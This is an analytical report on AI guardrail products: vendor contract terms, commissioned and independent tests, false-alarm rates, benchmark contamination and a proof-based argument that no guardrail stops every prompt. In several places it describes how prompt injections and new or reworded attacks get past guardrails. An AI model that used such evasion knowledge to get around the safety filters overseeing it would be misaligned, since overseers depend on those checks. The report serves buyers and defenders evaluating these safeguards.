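| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Product Terms, August 2026; Customer Agreement, undated | Customer Agreement, 1 June 2026; Service Terms, 11 May 2026 |
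| Performance promise for hosted services | Meets the service level agreement | None beyond any service level agreement |
| Cap on ordinary claims | 12 months' fees for the product | 12 months' fees for the service |
| Intellectual property claims over AI output | Microsoft defends and pays, for covered products | AWS defends and pays, for listed services |
| Filter condition | Buyer must not disable filters and must add any required safeguards | Buyer must not interfere with available filters or fail to enable them |
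| Claims that the buyer's use harmed others | Buyer defends Microsoft, without a cap | Buyer defends and indemnifies AWS, without a cap |

Bedrock Guardrails was not on AWS's list of indemnified services in May. According to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in terms, AWS added two AI agents and Amazon Quick to the list in August, and ConductAtlas recorded the addition of AWS Elemental Inference in October. Adding Guardrails might not help buyers much, because the indemnity covers infringing output and a guardrail mainly judges output that another model wrote.

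The choice of model matters more. If the shop's chatbot runs on one of Amazon's own Nova models, the indemnity can apply. If it runs on an Anthropic model, Anthropic is the seller, under its own terms, as AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains. Similarly, Microsoft has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly, but not Anthropic's models or the open models it offers from other catalogues. A buyer who chose a model because a well-known company hosts it may be relying on an evaluation that the company never did.

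AWS's agreement also replaces all earlier representations between AWS and the customer, written or spoken, including the "up to 88%" on its product page. AWS refuses to be bound by additional terms connected with a customer's request for proposals or questionnaire. A procurement officer might therefore accept reassuring answers about a guardrail as assurance, then find that none of them is part of the contract. Some laws limit how far a company can disclaim its own statements, but a buyer would have to rely on them in a dispute.

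The terms also change often. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions in 2026 to its section on responsible use of AI, the latest on 15 November. In June, Microsoft made customers "solely responsible" for any AI application they built. By August, it had removed "solely" and made the customer responsible for the application's "design, development and use", which is slightly better for the buyer. Other changes can hurt buyers. SAMexpert found that in June Microsoft had dropped, without announcing it, a copyright designation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Microsoft at least fixes its terms for the length of a subscription, while AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version.

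These contract terms are older than the concerns about AI they may seem to address. Microsoft's subscription agreement of March 2019 already limited its warranty to the service level agreement and its liability to 12 months' payments. There are good reasons for such limits. A vendor that charges a shop a few hundred dollars a month cannot take on every loss the shop might suffer, especially when the shop chooses the filter strength, writes the instructions and decides whether the chatbot may issue refunds. Unlimited liability would raise prices for everyone, including careful customers. Still, a vendor can limit its liability without publishing a performance figure that it won't guarantee.

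### The error rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It told hospitals that the software had a very low error rate, which it had measured itself. This is the same kind of assurance that guardrail vendors give, although Pieces isn't one. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time.

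The figures concerned "hallucinations", false or misleading statements that an AI model presents as fact. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The two figures are equal. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital patients. If the rate applied to whole summaries, 1 per 100,000 would mean about 54 summaries with a severe error.

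A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check a random sample and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly three divided by the sample size. To support a claim of less than 1 per 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, one person would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, but no hospital could realistically have repeated it before signing a contract.

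The figure also depends on its definitions. If the rate counts errors per statement and a summary contains 20 statements, the rate per summary could be up to 20 times higher. Someone must also decide which errors are "severe". A wrong dose surely qualifies, but a missing allergy might count as an omission rather than a hallucination, and so be excluded from the figure.

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. His office said its investigation had found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The office hedged these findings, but in the same press release it also stated without qualification that Pieces had made deceptive claims.

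Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that this rate was the settlement's sole focus. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. Because the case settled, no court decided who was right. The case is therefore good evidence that a state will challenge an AI vendor's accuracy figure, but much weaker evidence that Pieces's figure was false.

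Pieces signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* says the company must clearly define any metric it advertises. It must also disclose how it calculates the metric and any known risk of error, according to State AG Report. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says Pieces can instead have a third-party auditor substantiate its metrics. The promise lasts five years, though Pieces says the state can rescind it on request after one.

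Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. But the duties Pieces accepted concern what it tells customers, and they don't compensate a hospital that had relied on the old figures. Paxton also put some of the responsibility on buyers, saying they must consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their staff accordingly.

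### Whether liability cures the conflict

Some would argue that a vendor's conflict of interest matters little as long as the vendor pays when its product fails. This is plausible. Suppose improving a filter would cost a vendor $1 million and save $5 million in losses across all its customers. If the vendor bears those losses, it has a clear financial reason to improve the filter. If customers bear 95% of them, the vendor saves only $250,000 and needs some other reason to spend the money, such as its reputation.

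The copyright indemnities are close to the first situation, so Microsoft and AWS have a direct financial reason to make their protected-material filters work. The standard terms put the vendors much nearer the second situation for hate speech, invented refund policies or dangerous advice. A buyer might reasonably trust a vendor's copyright filter more than its other filters, even without test results for any of them.

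Even for covered losses, a vendor that pays for missed copying but not for its customers' lost sales would rather its filter blocked too much than too little. An indemnity also gives a vendor a reason to reduce losses, but not necessarily to describe its product accurately. A vendor could pay every valid copyright claim on time and still advertise its best test result as if it were typical. It might even publish less, since a table of known misses would help anyone suing one of its customers.

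Deception law applies to the claim itself, so a vendor cannot escape it by adding a disclaimer to a customer's contract, which the state never signed. Texas also did not have to wait for a patient to be hurt. But hospitals were already using the software when the attorney general acted, and an office with limited staff can investigate only a few vendors. Enforcement might also lead cautious vendors to make vaguer claims, because "industry-leading" is harder to disprove than "less than 1 per 100,000." The Pieces settlement partly guards against this by requiring definitions, but it binds only Pieces.

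A warranty on the performance figures would help more. Microsoft already promises that installed software will perform substantially as documented. A vendor could make the same promise for a hosted guardrail, stating its detection rate and false-alarm rate on an agreed set of test items. A refund would not cover a large loss, but the vendor would have to define its figures before the sale and keep them accurate after each update. The buyer could also make a claim under the warranty without waiting for an accident. Both sides would still have to agree on who runs the test.

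## F5 and NSS Labs: testing paid for or shaped by vendors

A vendor that doesn't want to mark its own work can hire an outside laboratory. F5, an American network security company, did so in early 2026 for its own product, AI Guardrails. F5 "engaged" SecureIQLab, a security testing firm in Texas, which ran 19,679 attacks against the product. Maddison (2026), in *Independent tests reveal F5 provides strong protection*, reports that the guardrail blocked 19,356 of them, or 98.36%. (John Maddison is F5's chief marketing officer.)

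F5 states that it did not help design or run the test. If so, SecureIQLab chose the attacks, which is a clear improvement on AWS's unexplained 88%. But F5 chose the laboratory and the product. In its public account, F5 does not say who chose the guardrail's settings or whether it could have withheld a poor result.

F5 also calls the test "100% Independent & Objective". Keeping F5 out of the test's design supports "Independent" more than "Objective", because SecureIQLab may still hope for repeat business from F5. F5's *Third-party testing* page features at least three SecureIQLab reports. There is no sign that SecureIQLab biased its findings. The more practical concern is how much the 98.36% figure leaves out.

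### Which attacks got through

The guardrail missed 323 attacks, and it missed some kinds far more often than others. F5 gives scores for six of the ten categories.

| Attack category | Blocked | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 99.72% | about 1 in 357 |
| Harmful content and bias | 99.67% | about 1 in 303 |
| Prompt injection | 99.33% | about 1 in 149 |
| Sensitive data leakage | 99.01% | about 1 in 101 |
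| Excessive agency (an AI agent exceeding its authority) | 98.68% | about 1 in 76 |
| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% | about 1 in 23 |

Maddison's post gives the first five scores, all above the overall figure. F5 deserves some credit for publishing the lowest score on its separate page about the test.

The other four scores appear in neither place. If all ten categories were the same size, the six known scores would account for about 155 of the misses, and the other four categories would average about 97.9%. But if the sizes differ, a category with only 300 attacks could contain 150 of the misses, a detection rate of 50%, and the headline score would still be 98.36%. F5 offers the full report as a download, and a buyer should look for these four scores first.

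The headline score also depends on the mix of attacks, because it pools them all. F5 would have scored 99.7% on a test made up only of toxic-output attacks and 95.7% on one made up only of unsafe-output attacks. Someone had to choose a mix between these extremes, since neither would be sensible.

### What the margin of error covers

F5 is right that the number of cases gives "statistical confidence". For a result of 98.36% on 19,679 cases, the standard error is the square root of 0.9836 × 0.0164 ÷ 19,679, or about 0.09 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 98.18% to 98.54%.

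However, the interval only shows how far the score might move if SecureIQLab drew another 19,679 attacks from the same pool, not whether that pool resembles the messages a bank or a furniture shop receives.

The formula also treats every attack as independent evidence. Testers often produce many attacks by rewording or encoding a smaller set. Suppose, for illustration, that all 19,679 came from 200 originals, and that all versions of an original succeeded or failed together. The effective sample would be 200, and the interval would widen to about 1.8 percentage points either way.

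A second SecureIQLab test shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. The lab added AI Guardrails to F5's web firewall and tested the combination with about 2,000 attacks and harmless items. Adding the guardrail raised protection against attacks on language models from 19% to 97%, which is good evidence that it blocks attacks a web firewall can't. But it blocked 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% in the first test, so the share that got through was more than seven times as high. The second test was much smaller and had a different set-up, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, a buyer who used the 0.18-point margin to predict later results would not have expected a gap this large.

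Real attackers also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.64% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one through. Attempts are rarely independent in practice, and a vendor may spot and ban a persistent attacker. Even so, a high block rate protects less against one determined attacker than it suggests.

### A million requests

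All 19,679 test cases were attacks, so a guardrail that blocked every message would have scored 100%. A buyer needs the false-alarm rate to rule that out, but F5 doesn't report it on its page or in Maddison's post.

SecureIQLab knows how to measure false alarms. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out a separate test that no vendor commissioned. Eight of the 32 scenarios use harmless requests that look suspicious, including staff training material about prompt injection, an invoice number that resembles a password, a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card, and a request to summarise a long contract. A guardrail tuned only to stop attacks could easily block all four.

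A hypothetical company's chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. If the guardrail catches 98.36% of the harmful requests, it stops about 984 and misses about 16. The number of harmless requests it blocks depends on the false-alarm rate, which is invented here.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
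|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 984 | 999 | about 50% |
| 1% | 984 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 5% | 984 | 49,950 | about 2% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten of every eleven blocked requests are harmless. An employee who spent a minute on each of the 10,974 blocked requests would need about 183 hours. Perfect detection would stop only 16 more harmful requests, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would let through 8,991 more harmless ones. For many companies, the false-alarm rate, which F5 leaves out, would therefore matter more than any further improvement in the detection rate it advertises.

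*Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper by the European analyst firm KuppingerCole, treats false-alarm rates as a core requirement for buyers and uses the F5 test as its worked example. Its public summary repeats the 98.36% without giving a false-alarm rate. F5 distributes the paper to potential customers through a page titled *KuppingerCole's AI guardrail playbook*, and neither that page nor the summary states who paid for the paper. The framework may be sound, but the 98.36% in F5's post, on F5's page and in the paper comes from a single test.

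### Who decides whether a result comes out

A commissioned test can be accurate in every detail and still mislead buyers if the client controls publication. Suppose ten vendors each commission a test, and five score 97% and five score 80%. If the contracts let vendors keep their results private, the low scorers will probably do so. Buyers will then see only the five scores of 97%, although the average across all ten products is 88.5%.

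SecureIQLab has stricter rules for its own test. It keeps editorial control, and a vendor can opt out only if the product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing would not serve the public interest. A vendor that opts out after testing appears in the results as "Tested, not published", so buyers at least learn that a result exists. The laboratory could easily apply a similar rule to commissioned work by announcing each commission before testing starts and later recording whether the client released the report.

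Even those rules leave a financial link between tester and vendor, because vendors must buy marketing rights to advertise their results. A vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy them, so the laboratory earns more when products do well. SecureIQLab's *RSA Conference 2026* (2026) promotes the laboratory's non-commissioned tests with the line "Your vendors grade their own homework." That criticism is fair, but a laboratory that sells marketing rights also has a financial interest in the results.

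F5 is one of 18 vendors that SecureIQLab considered for this test. The plan, dated 4 March 2026, declares no known conflict of interest in how SecureIQLab selected vendors, and it does not mention that F5 commissioned work from SecureIQLab in the same quarter. Buyers comparing F5 with the other 17 would want to know that F5 was a client, even though this need not corrupt the test, and the plan could have disclosed it in one sentence.

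### Helping to write the questions

A vendor can also influence testing without commissioning a test, by helping to decide what testers should measure. On 18 March 2026 NSS Labs, another Texas testing firm, published two papers on how companies should judge AI security products. NSS Labs (2026) developed them "in collaboration with" AWS, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. The second paper, which F5 reproduces on its *AI security beyond the model* page, lists two authors from NSS Labs and five contributors: two from F5, two from AWS and one from Microsoft.

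The second paper is tougher on vendors than this list might suggest. It asks them to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and the false alarms that come with a given detection rate. It also calls for figures from real use over meaningful periods, with separate results for each underlying AI model. It advises buyers to seek independent testing before they buy and to negotiate a contractual right to attack the product themselves afterwards, and says vendors that restrict such testing "signal immaturity".

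The contributors' own advertising does not meet this standard. AWS advertises "up to 88%" without citing a test set or a false-alarm rate. Maddison's post, which F5 published five days after the paper came out, gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. This counts in the paper's favour, since vendors that controlled its content would hardly have included standards that embarrass them. It also suggests that helping to write a standard puts little burden on a vendor if nobody enforces it.

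Any influence is more likely to lie in what the paper covers. It concentrates on guardrails outside the model and argues that a model's built-in safety training cannot manage a company's risks alone. That is a reasonable technical view, but it is also an argument for buying a guardrail. The paper recommends contracts that include testing rights and, for critical uses, commitments on how the product behaves when parts of it fail. It doesn't recommend a guaranteed detection rate, which would cost vendors more. People outside the project can't tell whether the contributors influenced that omission, which is a common problem with this kind of involvement.

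F5 makes a fair case for taking part. In *Setting the standard* (2026), Ian Lauth, who markets F5's AI products, argues that the three companies see deployment failures and unusual cases that most vendors never encounter. He also concedes that the industry lacks broadly accepted standards for judging whether AI security controls work. A tester who had never run a guardrail for a large bank might well design an unrealistic test. Banks have this experience too, but the second paper names no customer among its contributors.

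### A test that vendors cannot fully rehearse

NSS Labs followed the papers with a test method on 28 April 2026. According to NSS Labs (2026), the method uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations and covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, agents' use of tools, and performance under load. As with F5's 19,679 cases, the number of distinct attacks matters more than the number of variations on them.

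Vendors also had a say in the method. NSS Labs offered them a draft in March and invited comments on the published version until 15 May. NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* describes work "behind the scenes with the major players" in the market. Vendors do not get full sight of the test cases in advance, which deals with the most obvious danger, that a vendor tunes its product to the test. But "full" could still allow partial disclosure, so NSS Labs should state what vendors can see.

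NSS Labs also tests each product against the features that its maker has publicly documented, so the vendor's documentation sets the scope of the test. This is fair to a simple text filter, which should not fail for ignoring an agent's tool calls when nobody claimed that it checked them. But a product that does a few documented things well could score higher than one that attempts more. NSS Labs says it does not aim to declare a single winner, so buyers will need to check which areas each report covers before comparing scores.

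NSS Labs has started testing and expected to finish later in 2026. No guardrail results appear to be public yet, so the method can be judged only by its design. The firm's tests of related products are encouraging because they measure false alarms. A June release, NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), reports alongside the detection rates that Zscaler's cloud security service wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate items. NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* describes firewall tests in which a Cisco product wrongly blocked about a fifth of legitimate traffic, a problem that a test using only attacks would have missed.

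### When a vendor went to court

NSS Labs has a long history of disputes with the companies whose products it tests. In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from publishing test results for Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for protecting laptops and servers. The company had earlier hired NSS Labs to test Falcon privately. It argued that NSS Labs had then obtained the software improperly for a public test, and that the test was flawed. The judge refused the request, and the results came out that week.

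NSS Labs widened the dispute in September 2018, when it sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of vendors and testers. It accused them of conspiring to shut out testers who did not work on terms that vendors accepted. No court decided whether this was true. AMTSO's supporters believe its testing standard protects against careless testing, and SecureIQLab designed its own test to comply with the standard. Testers must give public notice of a test and disclose how they funded it, and these requirements help buyers at least as much as vendors.

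In its 2019 settlement with CrowdStrike, NSS Labs acknowledged that it had not fully tested Falcon or properly configured its prevention features, and that the results were inaccurate. NSS Labs closed in 2020, and Vikram Phatak, who founded it in 2007, now runs its successor.

There is some truth in both accounts of this dispute, that a vendor tried to suppress bad news and that a careless tester damaged a good product. The settlement statement is weak evidence of what happened in the laboratory because the parties negotiated its wording. But if NSS Labs did test Falcon with its main protections switched off, CrowdStrike had a legitimate complaint, and the tester's independence had not prevented the mistake. CrowdStrike still needed a court order to stop publication, and the judge refused to grant one, whereas a vendor that commissions a test can withhold the report without going to court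 if its contract allows it.

### What testers need from vendors

The best argument for involving vendors is probably that an outsider can easily misconfigure a guardrail, for example by leaving one of its checks switched off. To address this, SecureIQLab's test uses each vendor's recommended default settings. Vendors then have two weeks to dispute their results, and the laboratory retests if it confirms a configuration error. It applies any change in scoring to every vendor and makes the final decision. Results from default settings suit a small business that will never change them, but they may understate how well a product would work for a bank that would spend weeks adjusting it. A tester could report results for both default and adjusted settings, as long as buyers can see how much work the adjustments took.

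Vendors also have to fix what testers find. The November 2025 release *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* describes how NSS Labs got attacks past a Fortinet firewall by disguising them at the network level. Fortinet quickly updated the product, and its overall score rose from 79.24% to 99.24% on a retest. This was good for customers, and it would have taken longer if NSS Labs and Fortinet had not been in contact. But Fortinet had seen which disguises worked before the retest, so the second score is good evidence that it fixed those weaknesses and weaker evidence about disguises NSS Labs has not tried.

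The exchange was useful to customers because NSS Labs had also published the first score. Anyone still running the older version could see that it was vulnerable and needed an update. If Fortinet had commissioned the test privately and released only the second result, those customers would have seen only the 99.24% score and had no reason to update quickly.

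## Guardrail comparisons by rivals, consultants and academics

A vendor may be able to keep a poor result private if it commissioned the test, but not if a competitor, consultancy or university tested its guardrail uninvited. Several of these outsiders have published comparisons, and their results differ widely. Amazon's guardrail caught 5.7% of the harmful prompts in one comparison and 87.2% in another.

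### Sellers that win their own tests

GuardionAI's own product, ModernGuard, ranks first in the company's *Agent Security Benchmark*. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, is 86.3%, compared with 43.0% for Microsoft, 18.7% for Google and 10.8% for Amazon. GuardionAI calls its benchmarks "independent" and recommends them for procurement.

GuardionAI also publishes each product's precision, detection rate and false-alarm rate. Together, these imply that about 59% of the test prompts were harmful, so a guardrail that blocked every message would score about 74% and take second place.

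ModernGuard blocked 16.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% for Amazon's guardrail. If these rates held for the furniture shop's 10,000 messages a month, ModernGuard would catch about 85 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly block about 1,600 harmless ones. Amazon's guardrail would wrongly block only about 30 but catch about six harmful ones, so the shop might reasonably reject both.

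None of this is good evidence about either product's quality, because the seller of one of them chose the prompts, the settings and the metric. The 16.3% figure may be the most believable, since GuardionAI had no reason to exaggerate its own false alarms.

A second comparison comes from the company behind DKnownAI Guard, one of the guardrails tested. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, drew 1,018 prompts from eight public datasets. Every prompt was originally labelled harmful, but the researchers relabelled them and judged 166 harmless. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of the rest, ahead of products from Lakera (95.3%), Amazon (87.2%) and Microsoft (83.9%). It also allowed the most harmless prompts, 150 of the 166, one more than Amazon's guardrail.

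Changing one label could have erased that lead. The researchers relabelled the prompts before running the products, which limits the scope for bias, but they don't report how often the labellers agreed. They also decided what counted as a block, accepting any severity score above zero from Microsoft's product but requiring high confidence from Lakera's. Microsoft's last place on harmless prompts may partly reflect that choice.

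Lakera runs its own test, PINT, which Lakera (2024) describes as "neutral". Lakera's product scores highest at 98.1%, Amazon's is second at 92.8%, and Microsoft's is further down at 84.3%. The scores date from different periods, Microsoft's from April 2024 and Amazon's from February 2025.

A vendor can come first in its own test without cheating, because its engineers build the product to stop the attacks they consider important and then fill the test with attacks of the same kinds. A vendor that came third would also be less likely to publish the results. For both reasons, a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's first place in its own test.

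### Consultants and default settings

Wavestone, a consultancy, had no product of its own among the nine it tested for *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. It used a public set of prompts, about two-thirds harmless and one-third harmful, and left every product on its default settings. The guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had F1 scores above 80%. Microsoft's never blocked a harmless prompt, and Amazon's was the best at stopping harmful ones.

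Among the other products, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI blocked every prompt and LLM Guard blocked none, so their results were useless. One-third of the prompts in this test were harmful, so a product that blocks everything gets an F1 score of 50%. On GuardionAI's mix of prompts, it would get 74%, so the same F1 score can reflect quite different performance in the two tests.

A product that blocks everything probably hasn't been fully configured. Wavestone itself recommends NeMo Guardrails to companies that need advanced customisation, which a test on default settings cannot assess.

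Wavestone then attacked the three cloud guardrails with an automated tool, and each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks. Raising the sensitivity of Amazon's and Google's products stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. Wavestone's conclusion that buyers should customise their guardrails is sensible, though consultancies also sell customisation services.

*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) reports a much larger test by ML6, another consultancy, with about 80,000 prompts in Dutch. Cisco's product came first, with an F1 score of 84.5%. Google's caught slightly more harmful prompts but wrongly blocked 15.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 8.9% for Cisco's. Sendín's biography, below the article, lists Cisco among his industry collaborations. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, but it should have been disclosed next to the ranking.

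Three of these tests report both detection and false-alarm rates for Amazon and Microsoft.

| | GuardionAI | Sendín | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of prompts | about 59% | 37% | 84% |
| Set-up | Attack filters only, medium to medium-high | Default or near-default, in Dutch | Any attack or content filter counts |
| Amazon: harmful prompts caught | 5.7% | 32.7% | 87.2% |
| Amazon: harmless prompts blocked | 0.3% | 6.9% | 10.2% |
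| Microsoft: harmful prompts caught | 27.9% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Microsoft: harmless prompts blocked | 2.4% | 10.9% | 14.5% |

For both vendors, detection and false alarms rise together from left to right. Increasingly strict set-ups would produce this pattern, although the prompts also differed. Amazon's guardrail catches less than Microsoft's in two tests and more in the third. Averaging these figures would mislead a buyer, because the tests used different configurations for different tasks.

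### The ten-model study

Academics usually have less to sell, though two of the researchers on Kang and colleagues' test worked for a security company. Young (2025), an academic working alone, tested ten publicly downloadable guardrail models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones.

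Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points, or 63% in relative terms. Young mostly writes "percentage points" but sometimes just "57.2%", which a reader could take to mean a fall from 91% to about 39%.

The comparison disadvantages guardrails that rarely block anything, because only 7% of the new prompts were harmless, compared with about 38% of the public ones. These guardrails get nearly all harmless prompts right, so their accuracy will drop on the new set even if they detect harm equally well in both. The published totals are detailed enough to estimate detection rates. The ranges below allow for the ten harmless prompts in the new set, whose results Young doesn't list separately.

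| Guardrail | Fall in accuracy | Detection rate, public prompts | Detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 45.6 points | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 27.8 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The two strongest guardrails were much worse at detecting harm on the new set, and the drop far exceeded that set's margin of error of about eight points. The accuracy of Meta's model fell almost entirely because the mix of prompts changed, since the model missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young's conclusion that all the models degraded substantially on new attacks therefore does not hold for every model.

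Two of the guardrails sometimes answered harmful prompts, which is worse than failing to detect them. This happened in 13.6% of one model's responses and 11.1% of the other's. A buyer would want to know about this failure, but a detection rate doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary miss.

Results also depended on the test set-up. When Young changed the template of instructions around each prompt, the accuracy of Google's smaller ShieldGemma model ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A tester who chose the wrong template could make a competent product look poor.

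An outside test does not settle which product is best, either. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* promotes the company's results on GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission built. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranked in the top three on that benchmark. In Young's study, the same model came seventh of ten, with an accuracy of 55.5%, although it lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts. IBM could advertise the better result without influencing either test.

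Young left out commercial services such as OpenAI's moderation tool because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Academic evidence is therefore scarcest for closed products, where buyers rely most on the vendor's own claims.

### When the test is in the training data

A guardrail may score well on a public test because its training data included the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the guardrail classifies 400 of them correctly because it memorized them in training. It classifies 60% of the other 600 correctly, which adds another 360. Its score is 76%, but a buyer with new prompts should expect 60%.

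Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes a registry of guardrail scores that flags this problem. In its example, a detector from the company deepset scores 0.91 on a set of prompts, and the entry carries a warning because deepset trained the detector on that set. Two scores in the registry count as comparable only if they use the same version of the data, labels, metric, threshold policy and testing software. By that rule, no two columns in the table of Amazon and Microsoft results are comparable.

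Overlap is one of several possible explanations for Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall. The new prompts may have been harder, because Young wrote them in styles that he expected to succeed. A guardrail might also have learned the typical style of public test prompts without having seen those prompts. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples of an attack is a question that a staff trainer might ask in good faith, and a guardrail would arguably be right to allow it. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove overlap.

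A better experiment would be to rewrite the public prompts without changing their meaning or difficulty. If a guardrail's score fell sharply on these, memorisation would be a much more likely explanation. Checking the training data would be better still, but only the vendor can do that for most commercial guardrails.

Testers can also keep their prompts secret. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* argues that public tests for prompt attacks have become "uninformative" because developers have tuned their products to them. PINT's 3,007 prompts are therefore private, and Lakera states that no model, including its own, trained directly on them. But some of the prompts come from Lakera's database of attacks. If its product learned from the rest of that database, it would have an advantage over competitors even without seeing the test prompts. Secrecy prevents memorisation,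 but buyers have to trust whoever holds the prompts, so the holder should preferably be someone who doesn't sell guardrails.

### Vassilev's argument against perfect guardrails

Even a secret test covers only the prompts that somebody thought to include. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible prompt. The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

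The proof treats a guardrail as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer and get another forbidden prompt.
2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompts it must therefore be true that every program that prints them is longer than *n* bits.
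3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and print that prompt.
4. The search program is short, because the only part of it that grows with *n* is the number itself. If *n* is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020.
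5. This short program has printed a prompt that supposedly only programs longer than a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement.

The argument closely follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but it is hard to apply to guardrails. The checker cannot verify a truth about how long a program must be to print a prompt, but a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt breaks the policy. The proof doesn't show that this is ever impossible, and Vassilev takes the prompt from the set that the policy already blocks.

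The conclusion also needs the condition that the guardrail lets useful prompts through, because a single rule that blocks everything would resist every prompt. No guardrail may be able to meet that condition and stop every harmful prompt, and this is the claim that matters to buyers. It may well be true. Vassilev points out that ordinary language is endlessly ambiguous, and cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. Both points support the claim better than the proof does.

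NIST's account of the work recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage when one gets through. This advice is sound for certification even without the proof. A certificate that followed it would list the attacks and settings tested, the product version and the date, and it would expire. It would not certify that the guardrail resists all attacks. It could also cover how quickly the vendor repairs newly discovered weaknesses.

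Vassilev's stated aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. A certifier could measure progress towards this, for example by recording how many hours skilled testers needed to get their first attack through. The proof doesn't measure this. It applies equally to a guardrail that misses one harmful prompt in a million and one that misses half, so it cannot help a buyer choose between them. If a vendor's product missed 40% of harmful prompts and a competitor's missed only 10%, the vendor could truthfully say that no guardrail is perfect, but the buyer should still ask why the competitor's missed fewer.

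### Testing on the buyer's own traffic

Buyers can avoid many of these problems by testing a guardrail on their own messages, with the settings they intend to use. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the share of harmful messages the guardrail misses. The furniture shop could run 1,000 real, harmless customer messages through the guardrail and count how many it blocks.

The sample should include messages that a guardrail is likely to misjudge. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that guardrails often blocked harmless requests to review computer code, so a software company should include plenty of those. Sendín suggests including messages from frustrated customers, who may swear after an accident, and words that look offensive in another language, such as "hoe", which is Dutch for "how". Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect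 AI Agents?* explains that most existing guardrails weren't built to protect tool calls, so a buyer whose chatbot can act as an agent should test those separately.

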